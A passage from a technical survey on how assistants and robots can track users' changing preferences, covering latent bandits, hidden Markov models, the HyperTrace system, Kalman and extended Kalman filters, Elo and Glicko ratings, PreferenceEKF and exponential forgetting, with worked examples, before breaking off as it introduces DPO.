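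One user's record is usually too short to estimate h accurately. A preference that changes every 200 picks gives about five switches in 1,000 picks, and a count of five has a typical error of about 45%. The designer can pool the fractional counts of many users, or start from a prior that acts like extra data. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) uses such a prior for a simulated recommender with five user types. The prior is equivalent to having already watched each type for 800 steps and counted four switches away from it, which gives an expected switch probability of 0.5%. Observed switches then change the estimate only gradually.

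The same team also built types from real film ratings. They took 1,353 users and 1,124 films from the MovieLens dataset, split the ratings in half, and grouped the users into five clusters on each half. They then made 100 artificial "superusers". Each behaved like one real user, then switched to behaving like a user from another cluster roughly every 400 rounds. The recommender had only the cluster averages from the first half of the ratings, so its types never exactly matched the superusers. It still earned more reward than methods that detect a change and start learning from scratch, especially early on. A version that kept revising its types during use did better in the long run than one that kept them fixed. But the superusers changed according to a Markov chain, as the filter assumed, so the experiment tests the effect of errors in the types far better than the effect of errors in the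 drift prior.

### When the type is missing or the timing is wrong

The beliefs always sum to 1 over the listed types, so the filter divides all its belief among them even if the user's real preference is not on the list. Suppose a user has no preference about length and picks each style half the time. At h = 0.05, two picks in a row against even the strongest belief can overturn it, and random picks often produce such pairs. The assistant would infer repeated changes of preference in a user who has none. The predicted probabilities c_t can reveal this problem, because over a long record of random picks, any filter that makes confident predictions will score worse than one that predicts 50% every time.

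Adding a single "careless" type is not enough to model a user who picks carelessly for an afternoon, because once the Markov chain enters that type, its state no longer includes what the user preferred before. Using four types, with careful and careless versions of both "concise" and "detailed", would keep that information.

People who share a preference may also express it differently. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) warn that a small set of types may not explain everyone. For example, two patients with the same condition may rank the treatments identically but rate their pain on different scales. Mwai and colleagues therefore define a type only by the order in which a person ranks the options. For each type, their algorithm finds the average ratings that best fit the person's answers while keeping that type's order, then weights the types by how well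 they fit. In simulations, it performed about as well as a method that was given the exact ratings for each type, and better when people used different scales. The algorithm assumes that a person's type never changes, so it would still need to be combined with a transition matrix to track changing preferences.

The Markov chain's constant switch probability, h, also implies that the length of a stay follows a *geometric distribution*, so the chance that it lasts exactly n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ · h. One step is always the most likely length. At h = 0.05 the average stay is 20 steps, but 23% of stays end within five. If someone wants detailed answers for the week before an exam, a filter with this prior would overestimate the chance that they had changed back by the second day, and underestimate it once the exam was over.

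A designer can fix this within the hidden Markov model by splitting a type into stages that produce the same picks. If "detailed" has four stages in a row, each left with probability 0.2 per step, the average stay is still 20 steps, but only 0.7% of stays end within five steps. Doing the same for "concise" gives eight states instead of two, which adds almost no computation. The designer could instead let the switch probability depend on the visible situation, as discussed earlier.

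### Learning preference modes by asking

Robotics researchers applied these ideas to people's preferences some years before they were needed for chat assistants. In 2019 Basu, Bıyık and co-authors proposed learning a person's *reward dynamics*, which consist of a reward function for each mood, or "mode", and the rule for moving between modes. They studied driving, where a normally patient driver may start to care more about speed after getting stuck behind a slow car or being cut off.

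Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the method in full. The probability of moving from mode m to mode m′ after watching a driving clip x is proportional to

G_mm′ · exp(u_m′(x))

G is the designer's prior on which switches are likely, and u_m′(x) is how strongly the clip x favours mode m′. The switch probability therefore depends on what has just happened to the person. For a writing assistant, x could be the last answer, and a rambling answer would make the user more likely to want concise ones next.

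Separate comparisons would make a change of mode look like noise, so the method presents comparisons in sequence. The person first watches a scene-setting clip, then chooses between two ways it might continue, then between two continuations of the one they picked. Each pair of answers updates a probability distribution over the reward weights of every mode and the weights that govern switching. The current mode is never known, so the update sums over the possible modes, as the forward algorithm does.

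The method picks each question from 10,000 candidates by estimating how much of the remaining probability the answers would eliminate. In simulations with two modes, this recovered the weights of one mode faster than random questions did. Weights converged faster for modes in which the simulated user spent more time. The switching rule took the most questions to learn. Bıyık also proves that this criterion is flawed because it gives the best possible score to a question whose options are all identical, even though the answer would give no information about the person. For questions about preferences that don't change, he gets better results by maximising the expected information.

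In a user study, ten people rated cars that used the learned weights higher than cars that used altered or random weights, and the difference was statistically significant. But the two modes the method found for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart. Bıyık calls the study inconclusive on whether people's preferences changed. He suggests that acceptable driving leaves little room for variety and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. A model with two modes will return two modes for anybody, so a designer should check that they differ enough to matter before building a tracker around them.

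### HyperTrace: types written in plain language

A fixed list of types is hard to write for an assistant that handles every kind of request. HyperTrace, the system that Shen and colleagues built, has a language model write the list as it goes. Its working belief is a set of five sentences about what the user wants, each with a weight, and the weights sum to 1. After each choice among candidate answers, the system goes through these steps:

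1. *Gate.* A language model votes five times on whether the turn contains evidence about preferences. If the majority says no, nothing changes.
2. *Refine.* The model revises or replaces each of the five hypotheses in the light of the new choice.
3. *Filter.* The model scores every candidate answer under each hypothesis. The noisily rational formula turns the scores into choice probabilities, and the system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the user's actual choice.
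4. *Resample.* If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system draws a new set of five in proportion to the weights.
5. *Perturb.* It merges hypotheses that are nearly the same and fills the free places with ideas about other aspects of the answers.

When a session ends, HyperTrace moves the weight of each hypothesis in its long-term memory part of the way towards the session's result:

new memory weight = (1 − α) · old memory weight + α · session weight

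where α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) · √(1 − H). Here n is the number of usable turns and H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for five equal weights. Five usable turns that leave H at 0.9 give α = 0.31. The next session starts by retrieving the five stored hypotheses closest to the user's opening message.

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 real users from the PRISM alignment dataset, which records people's choices among chatbot answers, and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. The PRISM dataset is unrelated to the switching model of the same name. At each turn, HyperTrace had to predict the user's choice from earlier turns alone. The rival methods with a language model used the same one, GPT-5. The table compares HyperTrace with the best of its five rivals, which keeps a running summary of up to ten bullet points.

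| Choices predicted correctly after 20 turns | HyperTrace | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (real users) | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| PersonaMem-v2 (simulated users) | 37.7% | 30.4% |

The PRISM users had 24 turns each on average, so their scores after turn 20 are based on only about 200 choices. A seven-point lead on so few choices is encouraging but uncertain. HyperTrace also wrote answers that were closer to the ones users chose, and its final profiles of the PRISM users matched their survey answers better (4.19 out of 5, against 3.94 for the best rival). On PersonaMem-v2, one rival's profiles were slightly better.

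HyperTrace's accuracy depends on both the gate and the long-term memory. The gate skips 49% of PRISM turns, and removing it lowers accuracy to 50.5%. Removing the long-term memory lowers accuracy to 54.9%, about the level of the running summary. Tracing costs about 2.8 cents per turn, while a version that uses a smaller model for some steps costs 1.3 cents and scores 58.8%. When the researchers withheld 80% of the choices, HyperTrace still predicted 55.7% correctly, compared with 45.8% for the running summary.

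HyperTrace resembles a *particle filter*, which represents a belief by a limited number of weighted guesses. Unlike an exact Bayesian filter for a changing preference, it has no predict step. Within a session, the weights are a product of likelihoods, as in a static filter, and the system can follow a change of mind only when the language model rewrites the hypotheses or a new topic restarts the process. HyperTrace has no set switch probability, so nobody can say in advance how many contrary choices it will take to shift the belief.

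The system also uses each choice twice, once to rewrite the hypotheses and once to weight them. A hypothesis written to explain a choice will give that choice a high probability. Proper particle filters correct for this. When Hong and colleagues use the latest evidence to guide their particles' guesses, they divide each particle's weight by the probability of making its guess. HyperTrace makes no such correction because nobody knows the probability that a language model would write a particular sentence. A rewritten hypothesis also inherits the weight of the one it replaced, even though that weight was calculated for the old hypothesis.

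The five hypotheses also aren't mutually exclusive. In one logged example, a user asks for a recipe and the system infers that they want concise instructions, a baked dish, all the listed ingredients, brief serving suggestions and no digressions. All five can be true together, so a weight of 30% on one of them doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of being right. Shen and colleagues describe the weights as relative support and don't present the language model's scores as calibrated. The weights also tend to stay fairly even. In 300 scoring passes, their inequality averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 means five equal weights.

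The published scores aren't broken out for users who changed their minds. Most PRISM users moved to a new conversation between turns 18 and 22, and HyperTrace stayed steadier across that break than its rivals. But a new conversation usually brings a new topic, so this steadiness may not show how well it handles a change in preferences. The results are good evidence that several weighted hypotheses predict choices better than one summary, but much weaker evidence about drift. A designer could easily add the missing predict step by moving a small share h of each weight to the other four hypotheses before every update, though choosing h would require data from people whose preferences changed.

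## Tracking continuous preference weights with a Kalman filter

A hidden Markov model needs a short list of types. If a preference can instead take any value on a scale, an assistant can represent its belief about the preference as a normal distribution and update only the mean and variance. The *Kalman filter* does this, and it is exact if the preference follows a random walk and each piece of evidence equals the preference plus normally distributed noise.

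To fit the running example to this model, let θ_t be the level of detail the user wants, from 0 (a single sentence) to 10 (everything relevant). The user now edits each answer to suit themselves instead of picking between two. The assistant scores the edited version on the same scale, and that score is the evidence, y_t.

### One weight

The preference follows the random walk described earlier, with process noise Q, and each edit shows it with some error:

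y_t = θ_t + v_t, with v_t ~ N(0, R)

R is the observation noise. Write θ̂_t for the mean of the belief, which serves as the estimate, and P_t for its variance (not a probability). The predict step leaves the estimate alone and adds Q to the variance:

θ̂⁻_t = θ̂_{t−1}

P⁻_t = P_{t−1} + Q

The update step then moves the estimate part of the way towards the evidence:

K_t = P⁻_t / (P⁻_t + R)

θ̂_t = θ̂⁻_t + K_t · (y_t − θ̂⁻_t)

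P_t = (1 − K_t) · P⁻_t

The bracketed term in the middle line is the prediction error, and the gain K_t is the fraction of it added to the estimate. These formulas apply Bayes' rule to two normal distributions, so the new estimate is an average of the prediction and the evidence, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For a mean-reverting preference, only the predict step changes. The estimate moves towards the usual level μ, and the variance becomes φ²P_{t−1} + Q.

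Take R = 1 and Q = 0.01, so that edits typically miss the user's true preference by one point and the preference typically moves by a tenth of a point per step. The assistant starts with an estimate of 5 and a variance of 1. Before the first edit the variance rises to 1.01, which gives a gain of 1.01/2.01 = 0.502. If the edited answer scores 3.0, the prediction error is −2.0 and the estimate falls to 4.00. Three more edits give the following:

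| Edit | Score of the edited answer | Prediction error | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.00 | 0.502 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −1.80 | 0.339 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 4.1 | +0.71 | 0.259 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1.07 | 0.212 | 3.34 |

The gain falls because the estimate becomes more reliable. By the twentieth edit it is 0.098, and it then barely changes.

### The steady-state gain

The gain stops falling when the variance that each edit removes equals the variance that each predict step adds. Let M be the predicted variance at that point. The update step reduces M to (1 − K)M, which is MR/(M + R), and the next predict step has to bring it back to M:

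M = MR/(M + R) + Q

Multiplying both sides by M + R and cancelling leaves M² − QM − QR = 0. The positive root gives the steady-state gain:

M = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

K = M / (M + R)

With R = 1 and Q = 0.01, M is 0.105 and K is 0.095. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the same gain as K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, where q = Q/R, so the gain depends only on the ratio of the two noise variances. When q is small, K is close to √q. The settled estimate is a weighted average in which each edit counts 90.5% as much as the one after it, a forgetting factor of 0.905.

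Suppose the estimate has settled at 3 when the user starts a new job and begins to want answers at level 7. The first edit moves the estimate by 0.38 on average, and each later edit closes another 9.5% of the remaining gap. The estimate gets halfway after about seven edits and 90% of the way after 23. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the general time constant, −Δt/ln(1 − K), where Δt is the time between observations. Here it is ten edits, after which the gap has shrunk to 37% of its original size.

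If Q were 0, the filter would be static and its gain would keep falling towards zero. If it also started from a very vague belief, its gain at the nth edit would be 1/n and its estimate would be the plain average of all the edits so far.

The variance depends on Q, R and the number of edits, but not on what the edits were. Just after the user's preference jumps from 3 to 7, the filter's variance still implies a typical error of 0.3 points, although the real error is close to 4. A large prediction error moves the estimate further but doesn't raise the gain for the next edit. A period without edits does raise the gain, because the predict step keeps adding Q to the variance. After 100 steps without an edit, the gain for the next edit is 0.52 instead of 0.095.

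### Several weights at once

When θ is a list of k weights, the variance becomes a k × k covariance matrix. The observation is y_t = Hθ_t + v_t, where the matrix H specifies how the evidence depends on each weight, and Q and R are now matrices too:

θ̂⁻_t = θ̂_{t−1}, P⁻_t = P_{t−1} + Q

K_t = P⁻_t Hᵀ (H P⁻_t Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

θ̂_t = θ̂⁻_t + K_t (y_t − H θ̂⁻_t)

P_t = (I − K_t H) P⁻_t

The covariances let evidence about one weight change the estimate of another. Suppose an assistant tracks how much explanation and how many examples a user wants. Each weight has a variance of 1, R is 1, and for simplicity Q is 0. The user shortens an answer, and the assistant measures only the total length, which is 3 units below its prediction. The gain is 1/3 for each weight, so both estimates fall by 1. The two weights now have a covariance of −1/3, because if the user wants more explanation than estimated, they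 probably want fewer examples.

The next edit concerns only the examples and is 1 unit above the estimate. The filter raises the examples weight by 0.4 and lowers the explanation weight by 0.2, because the earlier cut now looks more like a dislike of long explanations. A method with a separate learning rate for each weight would leave the explanation weight unchanged.

### Corrections to a robot

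Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, applied this filter to people who correct a robot's movements. Their example is a robot arm carrying coffee near a laptop and a table. Each trajectory ξ has feature counts φ(ξ), which measure how much it passes over each object, and the person's reward is the weighted sum θ · φ(ξ). The standard method at the time, the Preference Perceptron, compared the corrected trajectory ξ_h with the robot's own:

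θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + α [φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)]

If the correction takes the arm further from the laptop, the laptop's weight falls. The learning rate α sets the size of every step, and the method keeps no record of which weights are still uncertain. If the table is near the laptop, a push away from the laptop also takes the arm away from the table. The robot then avoids both, even if the person wanted it to cross the table.

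Losey and O'Malley model the weights as a random walk and treat the corrected feature counts as a noisy observation:

φ(ξ_h) = φ(ξ*(θ_t)) + n_t

Here ξ*(θ) is the best trajectory for weights θ, and n_t is normal noise. The best trajectory isn't a linear function of the weights, so they use an *extended Kalman filter*. It replaces the curved relationship with its tangent at the current estimate, then applies the ordinary Kalman equations. H becomes the matrix of slopes, which shows how much each feature count changes for a small change in each weight.

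The robot already follows the best trajectory for its current estimate, so its own feature counts are the filter's prediction. The square bracket in the perceptron's rule is therefore the prediction error, and the new rule has the same form with the gain matrix K_t in place of α:

θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + K_t [φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ)]

The robot can also use the covariance to choose the situation in which it would learn most from a correction, because the filter can compute its next covariance before the person responds. A situation where the laptop is far from the arm's path is a poor choice, since no small correction would change the laptop's feature count. Once the corrections stop, the robot can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and preparing for the worst case.

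The test used a simulated person and 48 arrangements of the start position, laptop and table. The filter assumes that each correction is a noisy version of the best trajectory. The simulated person deliberately broke this assumption by moving only the point with the largest error towards where they wanted it. Over 100 runs each, the robot with the Kalman filter learned the weights faster than the one with the perceptron and lost less reward. A third robot, which also chose its own arrangements, did especially well when one weight was already known and the other was uncertain.

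At each step, Losey and O'Malley set the perceptron's step size α to the average of the gain matrix's diagonal entries. The comparison was fair in this respect, because both methods took steps of similar size. The Kalman filter's advantage must therefore come mostly from giving each weight its own step size and letting evidence about one weight update the others. The simulations used an *unscented* Kalman filter, which passes a few sample points through the true curve instead of approximating the curve with a tangent.

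Losey and O'Malley describe preferences as "noisily constant", and use process noise to allow for people who don't know exactly what they want. Their model could follow a slow change, but the simulated person's true weights were +1 and −1 throughout, so the result only shows how fast the filter learns a fixed preference.

Later work on corrections often assumes less about what they mean. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that the person prefers the corrected trajectory to the one the robot had planned, not that it is close to their ideal. Corrections then provide the same kind of evidence as choices between two answers.

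### Handling a choice between two answers

A pick is not a number on the preference scale, so the ordinary equations don't apply to it directly. Return to the original example, where θ is the reward advantage of a concise answer, and let y = 1 for a concise pick and 0 for a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a concise pick as an S-shaped function of θ. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is also p(1 − p). Using the first as H and the second as R simplifies the update to

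p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ̂⁻_t))

P_t = P⁻_t / (1 + p_t(1 − p_t) · P⁻_t)

θ̂_t = θ̂⁻_t + P_t · (y_t − p_t)

Duffield and colleagues approximate the log of the choice probability with a parabola, which gives the same result for one weight. They prefer this version because the designer doesn't have to specify an observation noise.

Suppose P⁻ is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.39, which means an 80% chance of a concise pick. Then P_t is 0.463. A concise pick has a prediction error of 0.2 and raises the estimate by 0.09. A detailed pick has an error of −0.8 and lowers the estimate by 0.37, which reduces the chance of a concise pick to 73%.

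Each pick contains little information about how strong a preference is. An evenly balanced choice (p = 0.5) gives as much information as one direct reading of θ with a noise variance of 4. The equivalent variance rises to 6.25 at p = 0.8 and to about 100 at p = 0.99.

With Q = 0.01 and an estimate settled at 1.39, the user would have to pick nine detailed answers in a row before the estimate fell below zero. The hidden Markov model with a 1% switch probability needed three. A larger Q would shorten the delay, but a random walk is still the wrong model for this user because it has to pass through "mildly concise" and "no preference" to reach "detailed". The hidden Markov model can jump there directly.

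### Elo and Glicko as simplified filters

Chess federations have run a stripped-down version of this filter for decades. The Elo system adjusts a player's rating after every game by a fixed multiple of the difference between the result and the predicted result. In the notation above, this is

θ̂_t = θ̂_{t−1} + c · (y_t − p_t)

with a constant c where the extended Kalman filter has P_t. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, derive Elo from the full filter by discarding information about uncertainty in stages:

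| Version | What it keeps about uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Full Kalman filter | A variance for each player and a covariance for each pair |
| Diagonal filter | A variance for each player |
| Scalar filter | One variance shared by all players |
| Fixed-variance filter | One variance, set in advance |
| Elo | The same, without the correction for the slope of the S-curve |

In this derivation, Elo's step size is the variance of the belief about a player's skill. A new player should have a large step size because their skill is still uncertain. International chess uses steps of 10, 20 or 40 points depending on experience, which correspond to c of about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.23 on the scale used here. The filter in the example above, with Q = 0.01, settles at 0.245.

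The Glicko system is almost the same as the diagonal filter. It stores a variance for each player, raises it while the player is inactive and lowers it after each game. As Duffield and colleagues describe it, Glicko also caps the variance, which avoids the absurd predictions that a random walk would give after a long absence if its variance could grow without limit.

To measure the effect of the simplifications, Szczecinski and Tihon simulated 20 players over 100 days and replaced five of them after day 40. The diagonal filter predicted results almost exactly as well as the full one, and Glicko was practically indistinguishable from it. The scalar filter adapted more slowly after the replacements, because one shared variance cannot describe both newcomers and established players. A larger step made Elo adapt faster but predict worse once the ratings had settled. The simulation did not test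 whether the methods could detect a change, because the program identified the new players to every method that could use the information and reset those players' ratings.

The advantage of tracking variances disappeared when the simulated results were very noisy, and real matches also showed little or no advantage. In the second half of the season, the diagonal filter's average log loss in English football was 0.974, compared with 0.976 for Elo. In American football the scores were 0.640 and 0.641, and in ice hockey they were identical. However, the filter's ratings settled sooner, after about 50 days of the 2009–10 football season, compared with about 200 for Elo. An assistant whose evidence is equally noisy may therefore lose little by using a fixed step, except with new users and users returning after a long gap.

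### How much the normal approximation costs

The extended Kalman filter is only approximate for picks, because the belief after a yes-or-no outcome is not exactly normal. Duffield and colleagues measured the effect of this approximation by comparing the extended Kalman filter with a particle filter and a discrete filter (a hidden Markov model of skill levels). They fitted each method to three years of results and tested it on the next year. The scores are average log losses, so lower is better.

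| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Particle | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Discrete | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

Glicko has no scores for football and chess because it doesn't give proper probabilities when a match can be drawn. The extended Kalman filter matched or came within 0.004 of the more exact methods in all three sports. Duffield and colleagues conclude that methods with an explicit model significantly outperform Elo and Glicko. The football and chess results support this, but in tennis the simple methods did just as well.

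TrueSkill2 also uses normal distributions, and its poor tennis score probably comes from fitting rather than tracking. The approximation distorted the likelihood that the researchers were maximising, so they did not find the best drift rate. A designer who uses an approximate filter to estimate Q from records could have the same problem.

Using the number of goals instead of just the result lowered the football models' log loss to between 0.950 and 0.954, a larger improvement than any change of filter produced among the methods with an explicit model. For an assistant, the equivalent might be recording how much of an answer the user deleted as well as which answer they chose.

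A normal distribution suits sporting skill, which usually changes gradually, but not a user who switches between two firm preferences. After a few conflicting picks, the assistant's belief should have two peaks, at "concise" and "detailed", but a single normal curve would put its peak between them, at "no preference". Particle filters can represent both peaks. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses one to estimate preference weights from people's choices. However, its filter doesn't allow for drift while nobody answers, because it leaves the belief unchanged.

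### PreferenceEKF: filtering a neural reward model

The methods so far assume that the designer has named the features a person cares about. Modern systems usually learn the reward with a neural network instead, which makes the filter's covariance matrix very large. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The 4,096 weights between those layers alone would need a covariance matrix with almost 17 million entries.

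Their method, PreferenceEKF, runs an extended Kalman filter on a much smaller set of numbers. It writes the network's parameters w as

w = A z + w*

where z has 200 entries, and A and w* are fixed. The filter tracks only z, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. The method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by gradient descent on eight labelled comparisons, for 420 steps.
2. Discard the first 20 versions of the network and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
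3. Find the main directions in which these versions differ. They form the columns of A, and the last version becomes w*.
4. Start the belief about z as a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
5. Choose a question, usually the one whose answer should give the most information about the parameters.
6. Predict and update, using the tangent to the Bradley-Terry curve, then repeat from step 5 for 60 questions.

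Each update uses only the latest comparison. The rival methods retrain or refit on every comparison collected so far, because otherwise they tend to forget the earlier ones.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. They used 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control problems that includes walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A program supplied the preferences by comparing the true rewards of pairs of short clips, and 5% to 15% of its answers were wrong. As each method learned, the researchers measured how well it predicted 3,000 other comparisons.

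PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods. It matched a fourth method, which samples the last layer's parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and took 12 minutes compared with about 780 for that method. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. Choosing informative questions helped PreferenceEKF little, and the advantage over random questions was not statistically significant. All the methods gave similar results when the researchers used the learned rewards to train control policies.

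The results were much weaker with human answers. None of the five methods predicted crowd workers' preference labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers disagreed with one another, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent. That is plausible, and an assistant with one user would avoid the problem, but the method is still unproven with real people. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

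PreferenceEKF has a process-noise term, which formally allows the preference to change. The term adds a variance of 0.0001 per question in each direction, or 0.006 over 60 questions. That is less than a tenth of the starting variance, so the prior allows very little drift. Zhou and Biyik describe the term as weak regularisation, a small continual disturbance that stops the network from overfitting. Much larger values prevented the network from learning at all, so there is limited room to make the filter adapt faster by raising the process noise, Q.

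The observation noise may also slow the response to a change of mind. PreferenceEKF fixes it at 0.07, whereas the update derived earlier used p(1 − p). With fixed noise, as the paper points out, the gain approaches zero when the model is confident about a comparison. Yet a confident prediction that fails is often the first sign that a preference has changed. For example, suppose a filter with one weight has a predicted variance of 0.5 and gives a 99% probability that the user will pick the concise answer. If the user picks the detailed one, the estimate falls by 0.49 with the p(1 − p) noise, but by only 0.07 with the fixed noise.

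The 200 directions could also be a limit. The standard version chooses them from eight early comparisons and never revises them, so there may be no value of z that produces the right reward function for a new preference. Random directions, which don't depend on the old preference, worked about as well when there were enough of them.

None of the experiments tested drift, because the true reward stayed the same throughout every task. Zhou and Biyik mention the method's ability to adapt to changing data as a reason to try it in robotics, but their results show only that it learns a fixed preference quickly and efficiently.

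## Giving old evidence less weight: forgetting factors and windows

A Kalman filter needs a process noise Q for every weight it tracks, and a designer rarely knows these values. Forgetting replaces them with a single number that sets how quickly to discount old evidence. A designer can also apply forgetting directly to the training examples, by counting older ones less, so it works even for models too large to have a covariance matrix.

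### Exponential forgetting

Take the user who edits answers to the level of detail they want. The filter's *information*, J, is the inverse of its variance, 1/P. Each edit adds 1/R to it, so when R = 1 the information works like a count of edits. *Exponential forgetting* multiplies the accumulated information by a forgetting factor λ, just below 1, before it adds each new edit:

J_t = λ · J_{t−1} + 1/R

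θ̂_t = θ̂_{t−1} + K_t · (y_t − θ̂_{t−1}), with K_t = 1/(R · J_t)

The latest edit has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the *effective memory*. It is about 100 edits' worth of evidence at λ = 0.99 and about 10.5 at λ = 0.905.

The information stops growing when each step removes as much as each edit adds, so (1 − λ)J = 1/R. Substituting this into the formula for the gain cancels R and leaves

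K = 1 − λ

With λ = 0.905 the steady gain is 0.095, the same as the Kalman filter's with Q = 0.01 and R = 1, so the two methods respond to new edits in the same way once both have settled. Starting from a variance of 1, forgetting gives a slightly higher gain than the Kalman filter for each of the first four edits, with values of 0.525, 0.367, 0.289 and 0.242.

Forgetting also works with a list of types. The predict step raises each probability to the power λ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which in the two-type example multiplies the log odds by λ. After a long run of concise picks, reversing the belief takes n detailed picks, where n is the smallest whole number for which λⁿ is below one half. At λ = 0.905 that is seven picks, however long the run was. But the belief can become badly overconfident at this λ, with odds of up to about 2 million to 1. In a hidden Markov model with a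 switch probability of 0.001, the odds never exceed about 3,000 to 1, and only five contrary picks are needed to reverse the belief.

### The sliding window

A *sliding window* gives the last W pieces of evidence full weight and ignores everything older. For edits, the estimate is the unweighted average of the last W scores. A fair comparison with forgetting uses W = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which makes the two estimates equally noisy when the preference isn't changing and gives their evidence the same average age. For λ = 0.905, the window is 20 edits.

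Suppose both estimates have settled at 3 when the user begins to want answers at level 7. On average they move as follows:

| Edits since the change | Forgetting, λ = 0.905 | Window of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Forgetting reacts sooner because it gives the newest edits the most weight, but the old preference keeps a small influence on the estimate. The window removes that influence completely after 20 edits, but the assistant has to store all 20 scores, whereas forgetting needs only the current estimate and its information. A stray edit also moves the window's estimate twice, once when it enters and again when it drops out, which may be weeks after the user last did anything unusual.

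### What forgetting assumes about drift

Multiplying the information by λ is the same as dividing the variance by λ:

P⁻_t = P_{t−1}/λ = P_{t−1} + (1/λ − 1) · P_{t−1}

Forgetting is equivalent to a Kalman filter whose process noise is a fixed fraction of its current variance, about 10.5% at λ = 0.905. It therefore assumes that a preference drifts faster when the assistant is less certain about it. That's an odd assumption, since a user's taste for humour doesn't change faster because the assistant has seen few of their reactions to jokes.

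A forgetting factor does little harm while evidence keeps arriving about every weight, because the variance settles and so does the implied process noise, at 0.01 in this example. But if evidence about one weight stops, that weight's variance grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step, without limit. Engineers call this *covariance wind-up*.

Suppose the assistant tracks formality as a separate weight, on the same ten-point scale, and the user's next 100 edits concern only length. If forgetting runs at every step, the variance for formality rises from 0.095 to more than 2,000, which is a typical error of 45 points. A random walk with Q = 0.01 would have raised it to only 1.1. The gain for the next edit that touches formality is 0.9995, so that one edit replaces almost everything the assistant had learned about formality, even if it was a stray. The problem affects more weights in a larger model,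 because more of them go unmentioned in any one conversation.

There are several remedies:

- *Discount per pick instead of per day.* This stops wind-up while the user is away, but not in the formality example, where edits kept arriving about something else.
- *Leak towards the starting belief.* If J₀ is the information in the starting belief, the predict step becomes J⁻_t = λ · J_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · J₀. Without evidence, the variance returns to its starting value and stays there.
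- *Cap the variance*, as Glicko does for inactive chess players.
- *Forget by direction.* The filter discounts old information only along the direction in which new evidence arrives, so a weight that nobody mentions keeps its variance. Control engineers developed this in the 1980s, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, adapt it to neural networks.

### A constant learning rate is also forgetting

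Many learning systems have no forgetting factor but move their estimate by a constant fraction α of each prediction error. Expanding that rule gives

θ̂_t = α · y_t + α(1 − α) · y_{t−1} + α(1 − α)² · y_{t−2} + …

Updating with a fixed learning rate α is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − α. A learning rate that shrinks as 1/n gives the static filter instead. Textbook proofs that a learner converges often require a shrinking rate, but a live assistant designed that way will respond less and less to new evidence. Elo ratings stay responsive to new results because their step size is fixed.

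*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) analyses constant step sizes in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches agents increase a hidden reward R by small gradient steps. It receives noisy gradients of R at points the agents chose and uses them to move its own position α with a constant step size, adding random noise to each move. In the long run, its positions follow a distribution proportional to exp(βR(α)), where β is a fixed ratio of step sizes. The observer therefore spends most of its time where the reward is high, and the logarithm of its visit frequency at each position recovers R up to scale.

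Because the step never shrinks, the observer can also track a reward that occasionally jumps according to an unknown Markov chain. Krishnamurthy and Yin consider rewards that jump more slowly than the observer moves, at about the same rate, and faster. They call equal rates the hardest and most interesting case. The limit in this case is a random process that switches whenever the reward does, rather than the smooth, predictable path that classical theory gives for a constant-step learner.

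The one-weight filter illustrates all three cases. Suppose a user alternates between wanting level 3 and level 7, and the gain is 0.095:

- If they switch every 1,000 edits, the estimate settles at the right level each time and is wrong only briefly.
- If they switch every 10 edits, which is about the filter's own time constant, the estimate swings between roughly 4.1 and 5.9 and never reaches either level.
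- If they switch at every edit, it stays within about 0.1 of 5, a level the user never wants.

The theorem applies to very small steps and an observer that can measure slopes, which a user's picks don't provide directly. It supports constant steps in principle but doesn't determine how large an assistant's steps should be.

### NS-DPO: discounting comparisons by age

Forgetting is easy to add to the fine-tuning of a language model, because all it has to change is how much each training example counts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It scores an answer a to a question x by how much likelier the model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

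r(x, a) = τ · log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x))

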